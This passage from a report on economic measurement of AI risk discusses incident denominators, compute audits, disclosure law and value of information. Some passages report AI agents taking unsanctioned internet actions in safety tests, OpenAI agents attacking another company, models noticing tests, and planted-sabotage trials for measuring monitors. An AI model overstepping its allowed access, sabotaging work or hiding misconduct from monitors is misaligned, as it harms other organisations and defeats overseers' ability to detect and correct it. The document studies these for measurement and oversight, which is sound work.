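Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job with its purpose, chip type and running time, then publish the totals for auditors to check. They doubt that the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, but think extra checks could hold the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to verify the cut in their example, where capability research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%. But if the error is 6% of all computing power, it is as large as the entire safety budget Anthropic reports.

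To gauge a developer's lead over rivals, outsiders can at least estimate who has the most chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the computing power that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use, whether or not they own it. Chips are a rough guide to who is ahead, because a company can waste them or find a better method. Errors in estimating the lead matter a great deal in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 90% if the lead is 0.1 and 50% if it is 0.5.

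### Whether safety work lowers failure rates

Chan and colleagues suggest recording how many of the AI's research outputs turn out to be faulty, and how closely people reviewed each one. A simple comparison of the two could wrongly suggest that review causes faults if companies review riskier work more closely. Suppose 2% of risky code and 0.2% of simple code is faulty, and a company reviews only the risky code. If reviewers catch half the faults, 1% of the reviewed code is still faulty, five times the rate for the unreviewed code.

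Choosing at random which outputs get an extra review avoids this problem. If 40 of 10,000 outputs are faulty after one review and 20 of 10,000 after two, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the extra review has roughly halved the failure rate. Developers produce enough code to run such a trial in weeks.

In another of Chan and colleagues' proposals, a company plants failures by instructing an AI system to sabotage work in a copy of its real research environment, then measures how often its monitors notice. If the monitors catch 80% of the planted attempts and 40 real ones in a year, the total number of real attempts is about 50. This estimate assumes that a system hides its sabotage no better when acting on its own than when instructed, which is the assumption most likely to fail in the cases that matter.

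None of this measures how much the chance of catastrophe falls, but measuring the effect on ordinary failures would at least rule out some of the models' more optimistic assumptions.

### Why incident counts need a denominator

Suppose one company reports 30 incidents in 10 million tasks and another reports 10 in one million. The second company has fewer incidents, but its rate is more than three times as high. The number of incidents can also rise while the rate falls. If use grows tenfold and incidents double, the rate per task falls by 80%. An insurer would still want the count, because it has to pay for twice as many incidents.

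Anthropic's monitoring figures are unusually good because they include the total number of decisions. Soni reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and that the company blocked about one in 47,000. That is more than 21,000 blocked decisions, which would sound alarming without the total. The figures don't show how many of the blocked decisions were dangerous or how many dangerous ones got through.

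A second system reviews what the agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 records of their work a week and sends about 50 of the most serious to people, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today reports that one to two records per thousand are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million records a week. People therefore look at roughly one in every one to two million records through this route.

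Checking a random sample of the unflagged records can rule out common failures but not rare ones. If reviewers read 3,000 records and found nothing wrong, the true rate of missed problems could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 50,000 a week. Planted failures are a better test for rare problems.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026 also include the total number of runs. Unsanctioned internet actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. The interval is calculated as if the runs were independent, so the real uncertainty is wider if many runs repeated the same task.

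Customers would see such actions at a different rate from that 8%. Testers often switch off safeguards to learn what the model itself will do, whereas customers use it behind filters, access limits and monitoring. Testers also choose tasks that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. To estimate the customer rate, we would need at least two more numbers, which only developers and deployers could supply. These are the share of real tasks that offer a similar opportunity and the share of attempts that safeguards stop. With invented values of 1% and 95%, the rate is 1% × 8.2% × 5%, or about one task in 24,000. At ten million tasks a day, that would be about 400 unsanctioned actions daily. Deliberate misuse could push the rate far higher.

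The public reports on the Hugging Face incident of the same month describe in detail how OpenAI's agents came to attack another company, which helps engineers find the causes and other developers look for the same weaknesses. But the reports cover only one event. Even if OpenAI published the number of comparable runs, one event would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times the observed rate.

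### Incidents that reach the news

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely heavily on news reports. Journalists probably hear more about famous companies and strange failures than about a faulty model that rejects loan applications. If the press covered 5% of incidents one year and 10% the next, the database would show twice as many incidents even if the true number stayed the same.

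Comparing two incident databases gives a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose one lists 200 incidents, the other lists 150, and 60 appear in both. The second database contains 60 of the first one's 200, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 150/0.3, or 500, and 210 appear in neither. The method assumes that incidents enter each database independently. If both databases draw on the same newspapers, they overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low.

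According to Soni, OpenAI said in September that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, and began with six. These first-hand reports should contain details that no newspaper could get. But the company decides what counts as unexpected, and readers cannot tell from six reports whether its systems are becoming safer without knowing how many runs there were.

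### Usage data and system cards

Developers could supply the missing denominators from their usage data. One study by Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, from about 235,000 people. More important for risk, Anthropic reports in its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. An average failure rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If a model fails at 5% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, increasing the share of long tasks from 10% to 50% raises its average failure rate from 8.5% to 22.5% without any change in the model.

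These studies describe one company's customers and were designed to measure how useful the product is. They would be much more valuable for risk models if developers also reported what permissions each agent had and whether anyone had to undo its work. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies list which actions their AI may take without human approval. They warn that the list may not match practice, because a person may approve everything without looking. A company could check for this by recording how long reviewers take and how often they refuse.

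System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, contain more about safety but are hard to turn into inputs for economic models. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that it expected its filters for dangerous hacking requests to step in 85% less often than those for an earlier model, Fable 5. MINT Research (2026) points out that this measures how often the filters act, not how often they are wrong. Suppose the old filters stepped in 1,000 times, 100 of them on harmful requests, and the new ones step in 150 times. The reduction is 85% whether the new filters still catch all 100 harmful requests, which would make them much better, or only 20, which would make them worse.

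### What a prospectus can add

A prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares to the public, can be a better source than a blog post because investors can sue over false statements. Anthropic filed one in October 2026. It has 335 pages, 93 of them on risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

The filing gives much less detail about what safety costs. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, a draft that Reuters saw in September described safety work as resource-intensive, with unclear returns, but gave no amount. In the draft, Anthropic also acknowledged that models may notice when it is testing them, which limits what the tests can show.

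We can try to estimate the missing amount. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that computing made up $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025. If all of that computing had been for research, and safety's share had been the same 6% as in July 2026, safety research would have used about $440 million of computing. If half the computing had served customers, the figure would be $220 million. Both estimates exclude salaries. Anthropic could narrow the range by reporting how it divides its computing bill between research and customers.

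The prospectus helps more with reliance on suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by some point in 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. SpaceXAI also builds models that compete with Claude, so a bank that uses Claude may depend on Anthropic's rival without knowing it. A survey that covers only banks' direct suppliers would miss this connection.

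It also gives a better idea of how much a developer could pay after a disaster. The newsletter writer thezvi puts Anthropic's available funds at $131 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is less than 3% of the $5 trillion loss in the earlier liability example, and the company has committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Its market value is much larger, but probably wouldn't survive the disaster.

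Even audited figures can mislead. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. According to thezvi, most of this came from an accounting rule that records a loss when the company's own value rises, and more cash came in than went out. An economist who used the net loss to judge how close Anthropic was to running out of money would wrongly infer that its cash was shrinking.

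### Satellite accounts

National statistics have a similar problem. Anton Korinek and his co-authors, whose estimate of US AI output appeared in the previous section, want statistical agencies to build a satellite account for AI. A satellite account is a set of figures that statisticians publish alongside GDP on an activity, such as tourism, that the main accounts spread over many industries. According to Clark, Korinek and his co-authors also want agencies, companies and universities to work together to collect better data, including data on how developers divide computing power between training models and running them.

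Their own results show why agreed measures are needed. US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, about 143% a year. Computing capacity grew faster, by more than 200% a year, because chips improved. Adjusted for better software as well, AI output grew by about 2,300% a year. A modeller could use any of the three as "the growth of AI". Spending or capacity is probably a better guide to the number of systems that might fail at once than adjusted output, which combines greater use with greater capability.

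An AI account of this kind would supply a growth rate and a denominator, but no data on harms. Many countries already publish environmental accounts that list an industry's emissions alongside its output, and statisticians could add incidents and losses to an AI account in the same way.

### What the rules make companies report

In the EU, the voluntary Code of Practice applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, signatories promise to give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and to report how they have assessed and reduced the risks. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Firms that build products on a model can get its documentation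 within 14 days. The public may get only a summary of that documentation or nothing, although developers must publish a summary of the training data.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

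The Californian law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* notes that Harvard researchers adopted the same thresholds for their study of AI-enabled terrorism. The MIT panel's thresholds were far higher, at a million deaths or $100 billion, so counts of incidents that meet the law's definition could not directly confirm or refute the panel's forecasts.

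Such thresholds also miss damage spread across smaller incidents. A hundred separate incidents that cost $50 million each would do $5 billion of damage, but none would count as a catastrophe. Most near misses are also never reported to the state under the Californian law. For example, an agent that broke into another company's network and hurt nobody would usually be reportable only if it had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

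New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers similar companies and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's House Bill 3773 covers deployers. Since January 2026, it has required employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. The law sets no minimum model size or loss, but a notice that a firm uses AI doesn't show how often the AI goes wrong.

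The White House has worked on a framework that would let federal officials review certain models for up to 30 days before wider release, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). This review could not provide data on what happens after release.

Much of what companies report stays confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. From 2027, its emergency office will publish an anonymized annual summary. Anonymity protects companies, but economists will learn little from a summary that covers a handful of incidents a year and has no figures on AI use.

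### Why companies hold data back

Some of the reasons for withholding this data are legitimate. A breakdown of how a company uses its computing power can reveal its next product, and hackers can use a list of agents' permissions to find where to attack. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) accept that disclosure may conflict with intellectual property, but argue that standard disclosures would let insurers, investors and customers reward safer companies.

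Their formula for the value of an AI project shows why a company might gain from sharing data. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the expected return:

value = E − λσ,

where E is the expected return, σ is its standard deviation and λ is how much the buyer dislikes risk. Suppose a hospital expects an AI system to earn it $10 million, give or take $8 million, and λ is 0.5. The system is worth $6 million to the hospital. If the developer's failure records cut the uncertainty to $4 million, the value rises to $8 million. The records could also show that the system fails more than the hospital thought, so the developers with the most to hide gain least from sharing.

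This leads to selective disclosure. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results for marketing and leave out weak ones. Customers could identify the weak companies by their silence only if they knew that each company had measured its failure rate and could trust the published figures. In theory, once the safest company published its rate, customers would then suspect the others, so the second safest would have a reason to publish too, and so on. But a company can avoid this suspicion by not measuring its failure rate.

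A company may also have a legal reason to avoid recording near misses, because a written record could help a victim's lawyers prove that it knew of the danger. Aviation partly solves this problem by letting American pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A similar scheme for AI would produce more near-miss data. It should probably not cover actual harm, because a company that could escape liability by reporting harm would have less reason to be careful.

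Even companies that report honestly may count incidents differently. If an agent tries the same forbidden action 50 times, one company may record 50 incidents and another may record one. Chan and colleagues add that an apparent attempt at sabotage may come from a misunderstood instruction. Companies would need common definitions of the unit of counting, the severity scale and the denominator. A regulator could define those three first and leave the harder question of intent for later.

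For the most sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reports to governments, which could then publish industry totals. Totals protect confidentiality less when there are so few developers. If a total covers only two companies, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. Totals also hide differences between companies, which insurers and researchers who build race models need to know.

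Audited access may therefore be the most useful remedy. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic relied on a survey about AI's role in research. The reviewers thought the survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because its sample was small. They also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a small mistake that readers of a summary could not have caught.

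Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees', Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Their value for research will depend on whether they can publish unwelcome results without permission and whether other companies let them measure the same things.

### Economists inside the companies

Some of the economists who built these models now work for the companies they study. Platypus Economics, a newsletter by a friend of Charles Jones, discloses that Jones is on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, and that his two papers on AI risk predate the move. Korinek is also affiliated with Anthropic. Clark, who co-founded the company, notes that most of the research on AI in GDP statistics was done before Korinek joined and outside Korinek's work there.

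An economist who works for a developer can see the computing logs and incident records that outsiders have to guess at. But the employer controls those data and has a large financial interest in what people conclude from them. The greater danger is probably that awkward questions will go unasked or awkward results unpublished, rather than that an economist will falsify a result. Nothing in Jones's papers suggests a bias towards his later employer, since they recommend spending far more on safety than companies spend. For work that uses company data, the best protection is to let outside economists rerun the analysis, under confidentiality if necessary.

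### Which number to measure first

It makes sense to begin with numbers that could change a decision. Platypus Economics gives an example in which a better estimate of the value of a life would not. Airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. Regulators value a life at $10 million, and airbags would still be worth buying if that figure were eight times too high.

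Jones had to assume how much safety spending reduces the chance of extinction. Suppose the US government is considering a $100 billion safety programme that it thinks is equally likely to cut the risk by 0.001 or 0.01 percentage points. With 340 million people and a value of $7.5 million per life, the benefit is $25.5 billion in the bad case and $255 billion in the good one. The average is about $140 billion, so the government should go ahead, with an expected gain of about $40 billion.

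If the government could learn the true effect first, it would cancel the programme in the bad case and avoid a loss of $74.5 billion. That case has a 50% chance, so the information is worth about $37 billion. A study of the value of life would be worth nothing here if the plausible range were $6 million to $9 million, because the average benefit would be between $112 billion and $168 billion and the government would go ahead anyway.

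The table shows what a study is worth if it identifies the true case only some of the time, since no real study would give a certain answer.

| How often the study is right | Expected benefit of the programme after a bad result | What the government then does | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $117 billion | Goes ahead | Nothing |
| 80% | $71 billion | Cancels | $14 billion |
| 100% | $25.5 billion | Cancels | $37 billion |

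In this example, a study has value only if it is right more than about two thirds of the time, because even a bad result from a less accurate study wouldn't stop the programme. A trial of extra reviews might not meet that standard alone, because it measures ordinary failures and the government cares about extinction. Several trials on different kinds of failure might meet it together.

Which numbers matter most depends on the decision. An insurer deciding how many banks to cover needs to know which of them share a supplier, and a developer deciding whether to slow down needs to know how far ahead of its competitors it is. Computing budgets and the number of tasks are worth reporting early, even if they would change fewer decisions, because companies already have these figures.

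The answer also has to arrive in time to act on it. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their measurements would reveal a problem only after it had developed. If the $100 billion programme spends its money evenly over ten years, a perfect answer after five years can save at most half of the $37 billion.
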